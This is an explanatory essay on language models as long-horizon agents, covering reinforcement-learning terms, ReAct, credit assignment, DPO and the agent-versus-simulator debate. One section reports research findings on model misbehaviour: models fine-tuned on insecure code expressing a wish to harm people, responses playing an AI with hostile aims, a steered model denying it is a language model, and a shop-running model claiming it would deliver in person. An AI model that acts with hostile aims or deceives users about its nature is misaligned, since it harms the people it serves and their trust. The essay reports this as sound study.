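# Language models as agents that plan and act over long horizons

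## Language models, agents and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to everything that might come next, and a simple program can use those probabilities to generate text, which is how chatbots work. In recent years developers have connected language models to search engines, command lines and other software, so that what a model writes can start a search or change a file. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define an agent as a language model that can act in the world on its own by calling other programs. Such an agent may need only two or three steps to look up a fact, but it can need hundreds to trace a fault through a large body of code, and an early mistake may spoil the steps that follow.

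Researchers describe behaviour that spans many steps with terms borrowed from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error from rewards. These terms were applied to robots, Go and video games long before they were applied to text.

### How a language model produces text

Language models work in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. They illustrate prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The network takes these tokens as input and returns a probability for each possible next token: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A program then draws one at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it appends the word and feeds the longer phrase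 back into the network, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the response.

A chatbot uses only this procedure to answer a question. The question is the start of a passage, and the answer is its continuation. The procedure never removes a token once it is drawn, so every token, including any mistake, becomes part of the input for all later predictions.

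The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, the network processes billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, typically mathematics. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training raises the probability of correct responses.

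This last stage changes a model's token probabilities substantially at relatively few positions, but those few tokens determine the direction of its reasoning. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) compared models before and after this stage, token by token. The probabilities hardly changed at more than 83% of positions under one training method, and at more than 98% under a stricter one. Where they did change, probability mostly shifted among tokens that the original model already ranked as candidates. The team then had the original model generate text and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. As the number of replacements grew, the original model recovered the gains from training. Inserting the original model's choices into the trained model's text eliminated those gains.

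*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar figure, with half of the total change falling on 5% of the tokens, and finds that almost all of the change occurred where the model had been unsure. The Qwen team's results show this pattern less clearly, since its less restrictive method also overturned some predictions that the original model had made with confidence. Neither measurement covers agents that use tools over many steps, as *What Broke & Why* used only mathematical text and the Qwen team used mathematics and science questions.

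### The basic terms

A robot vacuum cleaner will serve to illustrate most of the vocabulary, which follows OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*.

The *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the dust lies and how much charge the battery holds. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as the image from the robot's camera. Dust under a sofa in the next room is part of the state but not the observation. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as turning left. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each possible action a in state s. In front of a chair leg, the robot's policy might be to turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. In modern systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning means changing the network's parameters.

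After an action the environment supplies a *reward*, a number that scores what happened: one point for each gram of dust, say, and minus fifty for falling down the stairs. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, so a robot that collects 80 grams and falls once ends with 30. Often a *discount* factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

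With γ = 0.9, a gram of dust three steps from now counts for 0.73 of a point. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no end, because one point at every step then adds up to 10 at most. But on long tasks it leaves almost no reason to work towards distant rewards. Even with γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its undiscounted value. The Stanford course notes *RL Basics* explain the alternative, which is to end the run after a fixed number of steps and add up the rewards without discounting.

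A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including every observation, action and reward. For the robot, it is the log from leaving its dock to returning there. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by π(a | s) for the action and P(s′ | s, a) for the state s′ that the environment produces in response. Training can alter only π(a | s). Reinforcement learning aims to find the policy with the highest expected return over all the trajectories it might produce.

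States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Noughts and crosses against an opponent with fixed habits is an MDP because the board shows everything that affects what happens next, regardless of the order of the earlier moves. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives observations that may not reveal the whole state. Poker is an example, since the other players' cards are part of the state but hidden from the agent.

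In a POMDP, the past matters because it contains evidence about what the agent can't observe. In a card game, for example, a bet from two rounds ago is evidence about a hidden card. An ideal agent would keep a probability for every possible state of the world, given all observations and actions so far, and update it at each step using Bayes' rule. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this a belief state. Computing it exactly is infeasible in all but small problems, so practical agents use a substitute. For a language model, the substitute is the text of what has happened so far.

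Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use these terms to mark off agents from chatbots. Training a model to write one good reply is a degenerate MDP with a single step, in which the model sees the whole prompt, answers, receives one score and is done. An agent faces a POMDP of many steps, in a world that changes in response to what it does. (Whether each token or each whole reply should count as an action is a choice with consequences of its own.)

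### The loop that makes a model an agent

The usual way of turning a language model into an agent goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting". *ReAct* noted that earlier systems either reasoned in text without access to outside information or chose actions without reasoning in words about their goals. It combined the two by prompting alone. PaLM, a large Google model, was given a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with commands, and it continued the pattern on a new problem. For factual questions, it had three commands: search for a Wikipedia article, look up a string in the article, and finish with an answer.

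One of their examples asks what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the Apple Remote was first designed for. The model writes that it should look up the Apple Remote, and issues the search. The software around it runs the search and appends the result, which shows that the program was called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" fails and returns a list of similar titles. In its next thought, the model chooses "Front Row (software)", and that article contains the answer, the keyboard's function keys.

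In the formal description by Yao and colleagues, the policy chooses each action based on the context, which consists of all observations and actions up to that point. A thought also counts as an action, but it only adds to the context and doesn't change the outside world. It can still affect later actions, because every later token depends on that context.

ReAct's results in 2022 were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, it answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without actions. It did better at checking factual claims, and in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, it beat systems trained specifically for the task by 34 percentage points. When Yao and colleagues examined samples of failures on HotpotQA, they found that invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning without actions and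 none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same thought and action.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation of the household-game result. In its experiments, the method succeeded because the worked examples closely resembled the test problems, and even swapping in synonyms hurt performance. Alternating thoughts with actions contributed nothing. This is a serious objection to the prompting method, but it applies less to current agents, because their developers train them to reason and call tools instead of relying on a few examples in the prompt.

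Language model agents still use this loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Otherwise, the loop stops and the user gets the reply. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each call lengthens the prompt, bringing it closer to the limit of the *context window*, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once.

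The software that runs the tools and manages the context is called the *harness*, or scaffold. A *turn* is one reply from the model, often with a tool call, followed by what the environment returns. Bolin instead uses "turn" for everything from a user's request to the final message.

### An example: why does the new model score worse?

In 2025, two days into a month-long training run, engineers at Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models, noticed that their new 3-billion-parameter model was scoring worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage, despite having better training data. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, the training curve looked healthy, and the engineers had already tested the changes in design and data. The remaining difference was that the new model did not fit on one chip, so the software split its layers across two.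 The engineers trained a small model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. A single line of code had given both chips the same random seed, so the two parts of the model started with correlated weights. The engineers found and fixed the fault within a day and restarted the run.

Suppose an agent gets this job instead. Its context contains a description of its tools, mainly a command line on the training cluster, and a request to find out why the new model scores lower than the old one. A record of its work might begin as follows.

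In the first turn, the model writes that the gap may not be real, since the two models could have been evaluated on different tests, and it issues a command that prints both sets of results. The environment returns a table showing that both models had the same tests and the same amount of training, and that the new model averaged 48% and the old one 52%.

The second turn starts with the thought that something in the set-up must account for the four points. The model compares the two configuration files and prints the team's log of earlier experiments. The output shows four differences: the size, the data, the tokenization, and the split across two chips. The log contains separate tests of the first three but none of the fourth.

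In the third turn, the model writes that the split is the change to examine and launches two short training runs of a small model, identical except for the split. It receives two job numbers and an estimate that the runs will finish in nine hours.

The faulty line is part of the state, but no observation has included it yet, which makes this a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). If the only reward is a point for the correct diagnosis at the end, the agent has earned zero in the three turns so far, and it would have the same score if it had spent them rereading the data files.

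### Three meanings of "long horizon"

People call a task like this "long-horizon" and may mean any of three things.

In the older sense of the word, from reinforcement learning, a horizon is measured in steps and is the step at which a run ends. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it, and insist that this number is a property of the task, regardless of who attempts it. In practice the count varies with the worker, because one programmer may write in a single edit what another writes in twenty.

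A second meaning is the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses this meaning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It defines an agent's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the agent's results on many tasks. The third meaning is the time the agent itself runs, which METR warns against confusing with the second. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and take fewer actions.

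A task can be long when measured by the agent's turns, by elapsed time or by the time an expert would need, and still be short by the other measures. If the two comparison runs have already been made and saved, an agent might read the results, inspect the starting weights and find the repeated seed in thirty turns and twenty minutes, where an expert would need a day. If the agent has to launch the runs itself, it needs perhaps two more turns and nine more hours, nearly all of them spent waiting. A long running time is therefore poor evidence that an agent did something difficult.

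The difficulty of a long task depends on how much each step relies on the ones before it, not only on how many hours a person would need. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

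Two questions remain about the agent on the cluster. The first is whether "agent" is a useful description of it. Its three turns could also be described as a text predictor continuing a document about debugging, with no aim of its own, and the two descriptions may lead to different expectations about turn 300. The second is what training and surrounding software a model needs to reach the right diagnosis over three hundred turns that depend on one another.

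## Text generation as a sequence of actions

To apply reinforcement learning to a language model, a researcher must first decide whether one action is a token or a whole reply. When the model writes a single answer and gets one score for it, both choices give the same training signal on average. The choice matters more when the model uses tools, because an environment responds between replies.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described a text generator as an agent whose action is to predict the next word and which receives a reward when the sentence is complete. The networks produced summaries, translations and image captions, and the reward measured overlap with a reference text. In ordinary training, the networks had only continued correct text, but in use a network continues its own text, including its mistakes. Reinforcement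 learning removes this mismatch because the network trains on text it has generated itself. However, with 10,000 words to choose from, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, so a network that starts with random choices will almost never produce a good one. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started with a network that could already predict words and moved gradually to reinforcement learning, an order developers still follow.

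### Three formal versions

Let x be the prompt and y = (y₁, …, yₙ) the reply, a sequence of n tokens. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out the current form of the *token-level MDP*. The state sₜ is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Each transition deterministically appends that token to the state. The reward is undiscounted and is zero for every token except the last, which receives R(x, y), the score of the whole reply.

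The *bandit* version is a single-step MDP in which the whole reply is the action. Prompts come from a fixed collection and don't depend on earlier replies. The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, where a player pulls one arm and receives a payout.

In the *turn-level POMDP*, an action is again a whole reply, but the environment responds to it and the run continues. The state includes files, running programs and web pages, but the model receives only the text its tools return.

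| | Token-level MDP | Bandit | Turn-level POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and text so far | Prompt | Environment and conversation, partly hidden |
| Action | Next token | Whole reply | Whole reply, often with a tool call |
| Transition | Appends the token | None | Environment responds, often unpredictably |
| Reward | At the last token | For the reply | Usually at the end of the run |

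### Why the token-level and bandit versions agree

A model generates a reply token by token, so the probability of the reply is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | s₁) × π(y₂ | s₂) × … × π(yₙ | sₙ)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. This matters for *policy gradient* methods, which move the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward J fastest. For the bandit, that direction is

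∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

In words: sample replies, and make each one more probable in proportion to its reward. Replacing log π(y | x) with the sum over tokens gives

∇J = E[ R(x, y) ( ∇ log π(y₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(yₙ | sₙ) ) ]

The token-level MDP leads to the same expression. Its gradient weights each token by the rewards that follow it, and the only reward comes at the end, so every token has the weight R(x, y).

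Suppose a model must name its next debugging step in exactly two tokens. The first token is "compare" with probability 0.6 and "rerun" otherwise. After "compare", the second is "configs" or "data" with probability 0.5 each. Only "compare configs" earns a reward of 1, and all other outputs earn 0, so the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Let the parameter a be the log-odds of "compare" against "rerun", and the parameter b the log-odds of "configs" against "data" after "compare". The derivative of the log-probability of "compare" with respect to a is 0.4, and the derivative of the log-probability of "configs" with respect to b is 0.5.

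In the bandit version, the only rewarded reply has probability 0.3, so the gradient is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for a and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for b. In the token-level version, "compare" has an expected reward of 0.5, because half of its continuations succeed, and "rerun" has an expected reward of 0. The gradient for a is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12. The model reaches the second choice with probability 0.6 and then picks "configs" with probability 0.5, so the gradient for b is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

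The two versions agree on average, but they can treat an individual reply differently. Suppose the model writes "compare data" and gets a reward of 0. Trainers usually subtract the average reward, here 0.3, because this reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. The bandit version then gives both tokens a weight of −0.3 and makes "compare" less probable, although it was the right first word. A token-level method that used the true values would give "compare" +0.2, because it raised the expected reward from 0.3 to 0.5, and "data" −0.5, because it lowered the expected reward from 0.5 to 0. These numbers are *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each action is than the average action in its state. Working out which actions caused a result is called *credit assignment*. The bandit version also gives "compare" +0.2 on average, since its successes count +0.7 and its failures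 −0.3, but it needs many samples to approach that average.

The agreement also assumes that the current model wrote the replies. In practice the model has often changed slightly since then, so trainers weight each reply by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For a whole reply, this ratio is a product over tokens. If every token is 1% more probable than before, a 1,000-token reply gets a weight of about 21,000, which makes training unusable. Most methods therefore correct each token separately. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that this approximates the true gradient only while the new and old probabilities stay close. They attribute gaps between the two to updates made since the model wrote the reply and to small numerical differences between the generation and training software.

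### The penalty for moving away from a reference model

For open-ended text, the reward usually comes from a second network, trained to predict which replies people prefer. This network is imperfect, and optimising against it alone can produce text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore add a penalty for departing from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

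J = E[ R(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over replies sampled from the current model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every reply. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence.

This penalty is also a sum over tokens, and each token contributes β log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ). A token that is twice as probable under π as under π_ref adds 0.69β. As the tutorial *RL on Language under Single-step Settings* points out, an average divergence of ε per token adds up to nε over a reply of n tokens, so the same β gives long replies a larger penalty.

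The usual implementation applies the penalty at every token and gives the reward at the last one. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this a contradiction, because the reward model treats the whole reply as one action while the training algorithm treats each token as an action.

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp( R(x, y) / β )

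In the two-token example, with the original model as the reference and β = 0.5, the weight of "compare configs" grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, so its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.76. A smaller β would bring the probability closer to 1.

### Reading a model's scores as predictions of reward

Rafailov and colleagues used this objective to connect a language model's output with a central object of reinforcement learning. A *Q-function* gives the total future reward to expect if an agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. When the total includes the KL penalty, researchers call the function "soft", and the optimal policy follows from it:

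π*(a | s) = exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β )

Here V*(s), the value of the state, is β log Σ exp( Q*(s, a) / β ), where the sum is over all actions a. This value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A language model computes its probabilities with the same formula. The network first gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*. The software then divides the logits by a temperature, exponentiates them and scales the results so that they sum to 1. With β as the temperature, the logits stand exactly where Q* stands. Rafailov and colleagues then solve for the reward of each token before the last:

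r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − β log π_ref(a | s) − V*(s′)

where s′ is the state after the token. The last token's reward has the same form without V*(s′). The result is a reward function for which the model is already optimal.

Such a reward function exists for every language model, including one with random parameters, so the result is not evidence of foresight and leaves open whether the policy has goals. The result becomes informative when training ties the reward to something outside the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by training on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward network. If DPO reaches the optimum, β log( π / π_ref ) for a token is that token's advantage, so feedback on whole replies provides credit for single tokens. In the two-token example with β = 0.5, the optimal model's advantages are 0.18 for "compare", 0.28 for "configs"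 and −0.72 for "data".

To see whether this happens in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They planted errors in a correct summary, changing a job offer of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The per-token rewards changed at the false words and hardly at all elsewhere. This is encouraging, but they showed only a few examples and did not measure how often it works.

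The proof relies on the fact that appending a token involves no chance and that a text that only grows never returns to an earlier state, so the states form a tree. Rafailov and colleagues work backwards from the ends of its branches, and they state that the proof fails for MDPs in general. The token probabilities do not determine the Q-values or the implied rewards, because adding 5 to every logit in a state changes both but leaves the probabilities the same. The proof also describes the optimal policy without guaranteeing that training reaches it. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) objects that the optimal token-level policy is hard to learn from labels that only compare whole replies.

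### The dispute over granularity

Researchers disagree about whether training should use the token-level description. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that a single reply can be treated as one action (the bandit view) without losing anything, because only complete replies earn a score and the transitions are deterministic. They were criticising proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard method, which trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate the value of every unfinished reply. The critic is meant to reduce noise in the gradient. But a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradient is fairly stable and a critic's errors can only bias it.

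The researchers trained models to write summaries and dialogue, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference replies. On summaries, models trained with the whole reply as one action won 70.7% of comparisons, and models trained with PPO, which treats each token as an action, won 67.6%. On dialogue with a Llama model, the figures were 55.3% and 32.0%. PPO differs from whole-reply training in other ways too. Models trained with a plain policy gradient that also treated each token as an action won 70.4% on summaries and 52.3% on dialogue, so the choice between tokens and whole replies explains little of PPO's deficit. Sampling four replies per prompt and judging each against the average of the other three helped more, raising the win rate on summaries to 77.9%. These results cover only short texts, within a limit of 512 tokens.

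*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) uses a counting argument to support scoring each token rather than only the whole reply. With A possible tokens and replies of length H, a learner that receives only whole-reply scores may have to try all Aᴴ replies to find the best one. A learner that receives a score for each token can rule out every reply that shares a bad beginning. If a strong model would give some reply a probability of at least A^(−ξ), then A^(ξ+1) tries are enough. For two tokens, length 20 and ξ = 4, that means 32 tries instead of about a million. In the paper's experiments, training with token rewards from a DPO model scored 7.5 points higher than PPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality.

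The counting argument shows that richer feedback is valuable, but that is not quite the point in dispute. Ahmadian and colleagues assume that no true token rewards exist. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that even if token rewards do exist, a single score for the whole reply is enough for an unbiased gradient, provided that the score equals the sum of the token rewards. They also ask whether token-reward methods gain from finer credit assignment or from extra information in the added model. Their theorem covers the average gradient but not how many samples a trainer needs to estimate it.

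*VinePPO* (2024) provides better evidence for finer credit. It keeps the same final reward and changes only how training estimates the value of an unfinished solution. The model continues from that point several times, and the average result replaces the critic's estimate. In the two-token example, about half the continuations of "compare" would succeed, which gives the correct value of 0.5. On mathematical reasoning, this method consistently beat both PPO and methods that give all tokens equal credit. The paper also showed that PPO's critic estimates values poorly, so Ahmadian and colleagues may have been right about the critic but wrong that credit within a reply is useless.

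Equal credit is nevertheless still used for long reasoning. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 trained it with GRPO, which gives every token in a reply the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that the model averages about 23,000 tokens on competition problems. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that equal credit turns the MDP back into a bandit. In their experiments on school mathematics and number puzzles, a form of supervised training on the model's own correct and incorrect answers performed about as well as GRPO. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) still adopts the bandit view for tasks with checkable answers, because the reward depends only on the complete response. Long replies therefore don't require token-level credit, though *VinePPO* indicates that equal credit leaves some of the information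 in the samples unused.

How to assign credit is less settled for agents, because training has to credit the right turn and then the right words within it. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household agent whose possible commands differ only in the last word, as in "Walk to kitchen". Rewarding the whole command may raise the probability of "Walk to" as much as that of "kitchen", even though the agent was only choosing the last word.

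Treating every token as a step creates a new problem when rewards are discounted. At 0.99 per token, a reward keeps 82% of its value across a 20-token reply and 13% across a 200-token one, which favours short replies for reasons unrelated to the task. Wen and colleagues prove that the token-level and turn-level optima agree only if there is no discount within a reply. They therefore apply the discount only between turns, and their agents learned more efficiently than the alternatives in a cooking game, a household simulator and data-science programming. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) uses a similar two-level scheme, with separate discounts for turns and tokens. *SeeUPO* (2026) instead treats each turn as one action, on the grounds that this is the more natural way to pass credit between turns.

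*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) measured how uncertain a fixed reference model was about each token in runs of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Uncertainty about the tokens that stated the move correlated with how much rewards varied between attempts (ρ = 0.54), while uncertainty about the reasoning before the move showed no detectable relation. This is a correlation in one game with a small model, but it suggests that spreading credit for the reward evenly over a turn assigns most of it to tokens that matter little.

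### What changes when the model uses tools

When a tool returns output, the next part of the text comes from the environment. The probability of that output doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient, and the policy gradient remains valid when the model uses tools.

But what happens between turns now depends partly on chance. The same command may succeed today and time out tomorrow, so a good decision can end in a bad result. This makes it harder to justify reading log-probability ratios as credit. Zhong and colleagues' derivation contains a term for the difference between the value expected after an action and the value of the state that actually follows. The term is zero when a transition only appends a token, but generally not when the model uses tools. The total reward of a run then includes effects of chance that the ratios leave out. Rafailov and colleagues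 suggest training agents with DPO on full trajectories, but their proof does not cover that case.

The text is also no longer the full state. Suppose two clusters print identical configuration files, but only one of them runs the faulty line that repeats the random seed. An agent that has read the files sees the same text in both cases, but the same next command will produce different results. This cannot happen with a single reply, because the text so far determines everything that matters for the score.

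This makes the method behind *VinePPO* less useful for agents. A trainer can return to the middle of a mathematical solution just by feeding the unfinished text back into the model. But feeding back the transcript of an agent's first 20 turns does not restore the files it deleted or the jobs it had started. Agent runs are also long. Zhang cites agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens on a set of software repair tasks. Under equal credit, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same blame as each of the dozens of sound decisions after it.

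Zhang also proves that a text record can be insufficient to determine whether an action helped or harmed. For example, an engineer might restart a job whenever a warning light is on and otherwise leave it alone. The log of this work doesn't mention the light, and every job succeeds. The restarts may have rescued jobs that would have failed. Or they may have been unnecessary, and restarting a job with the light off would have ruined it. Both explanations fit the log, and no amount of similar data would show which is correct.

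The example depends on the engineer seeing something that the log omits. If a model chooses from the recorded text alone, its choice cannot depend on a light missing from that text, so comparing many of its runs does reveal whether restarting helps. The risk of misleading comparisons is greatest with demonstrations by people and with records missing some of the text the model acted on. Zhang proposes restoring the complete state before an action, trying the alternatives under the same conditions and comparing the results. A trainer can do this with a simulated computer by saving a copy of it, but not with a live website or another person.

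## Whether a language model is an agent or a predictor of agents

Any program that produces text fits the definition of a policy, which requires only a probability for every word in every situation. Even a program that picks each word by rolling dice qualifies. Adding a reward doesn't narrow the definition, because Rafailov and colleagues' formula supplies a reward function under which a network with random parameters is optimal. The agent looking for the fault on the training cluster would therefore fit the notation of reinforcement learning whether or not it had anything like an aim.

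Calling a language model an agent is informative only if the word helps to predict what the model will do. Suppose a model is diagnosing a problem, and by turn 300 its transcript contains dozens of mistyped commands. If it is working towards a correct diagnosis, the old mistakes should have little effect on its next command. If it is instead continuing the document in the most plausible way, it should be much more likely to mistype the next command, because a log full of mistyped commands probably has more of them further on.

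One way to make the term "goal-directed" more meaningful is to limit which reward functions count. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which are zero almost everywhere. An example is a function that gives a single point for reaching a certain place. A policy that chooses actions at random is close to optimal for hardly any of them. Xu and Rivera tried the definition in toy MDPs but only explored how one might apply it to large language models.

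### The model as a simulator of characters

People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and they wrote it for reasons. A network that can work out those reasons will predict the next word better. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models do this to some extent. A model can infer properties of the agent who probably produced a passage, including beliefs and goals, and these inferences shape the text it generates.

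A model can therefore represent a goal without having it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story it completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. The ending depends on what Linda knows and what David wants, but the network doesn't care who gets the job. It could just as easily continue a story in which David helps a friend by giving up his own ambition.

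On this view the network is a simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. The prompt describes a character, and the model plays it, drawing on the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training data. Because the description is short, the conversation soon adds to it or overrides it, and the role changes. An agent's transcript would work the same way, with each turn adding to the description of the character doing the task.

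Marks and colleagues extend this account to models that have gone through the later stages of training. They think those stages refine one character, the Assistant, and that the account otherwise still applies. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond that way. This explains the otherwise strange result that models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests went on to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a colleague's program is probably malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect disappeared, although the code was essentially the same. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no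 examples of Pangolin doing so.

Some evidence comes from tracing outputs back to training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which training passages had most affected particular responses of an early AI assistant. For two responses in which the assistant played an AI with hostile aims, the most influential passages for a 52-billion-parameter model were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Researchers can also move a model away from its usual character, the Assistant, by altering its internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to being a language model when asked, even while playing a human professional. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it denied this.

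Marks and colleagues also cite a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It seems unlikely that any reward taught the model to say this, but a simulated human shopkeeper might well say it.

They leave open whether the Assistant is the only agent present. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. Most of the experiments above can't distinguish these possibilities, because in both cases we would see only the character's behaviour.

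### Why a perfect predictor of experts can act badly

Predicting an expert and acting like one require treating the same data differently. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show this with an example in which a prize is equally likely to be in the left or right box. The training data record experts who know where the prize is and always open the correct box, but not how they know.

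A model trained on these records predicts "left" half the time and "right" half the time, which is correct, since it can't tell where the prize is. It also learns that a prize follows every choice. Now let the model choose. It happens to write "left", and the word becomes part of its input. In the training data, an expert writes "left" with probability 1 if the prize is on the left and with probability 0 if it is on the right. Bayes' rule then gives

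P(prize left | "left") = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now predicts a prize with certainty. But it chose blindly, so it would have written "left" with probability ½ in either case, and the correct calculation is

P(prize left | "left") = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The prize's location causes an expert's choice of box, so that choice is evidence of where the prize is. Because the location doesn't cause the model's own choice, Ortega and colleagues treat that choice as an *intervention*, an event imposed from outside, and leave its probability out when updating the model's beliefs about the location. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

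Over many steps, the error can outweigh the evidence. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator first plays machine 3 at random. If it treats this as an expert's choice, its probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 60% before it has seen any result. If the machine then pays nothing, that probability falls to 33%, which is still higher than at the start. The correct probability after a loss is about 8%.

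Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. Of the three imitators that treated their own choices as evidence, one settled on the best machine, one on machine 3 and one mostly on machine 2. The three that treated their choices as interventions all tried more machines early on and ended up mostly playing the best one.

Language models are open to this error because their own words and the user's are in the same stream of text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has too little information to identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now in the model's context, where it looks like a statement by someone who knew, and later text builds on it. On the training cluster, the equivalent is a sentence such as "the data loader is at fault". An engineer usually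 writes that after seeing some evidence, but a model can write it without any and then continue as an engineer with good grounds would.

How much harm this does depends on the environment. Ortega and colleagues point out that the two calculations give nearly the same result when observations reveal most of what the experts knew. An agent that runs a test after every guess should recover soon, but one that writes 20 pages of analysis between tests has only its own text as evidence during that time. A larger model trained on more of the same records would have the same fault, because the predictions about the experts were already correct.

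### What changes when a model trains on its own actions

The remedy is to let the model act and train it on the results. In the prize example, the model opens the left box in half of its runs and the right box in the other half, and it finds the prize half the time with either box. In these new records, the choice of box is no longer evidence of where the prize is. A model trained on them correctly assigns probability ½ to finding the prize after "left".

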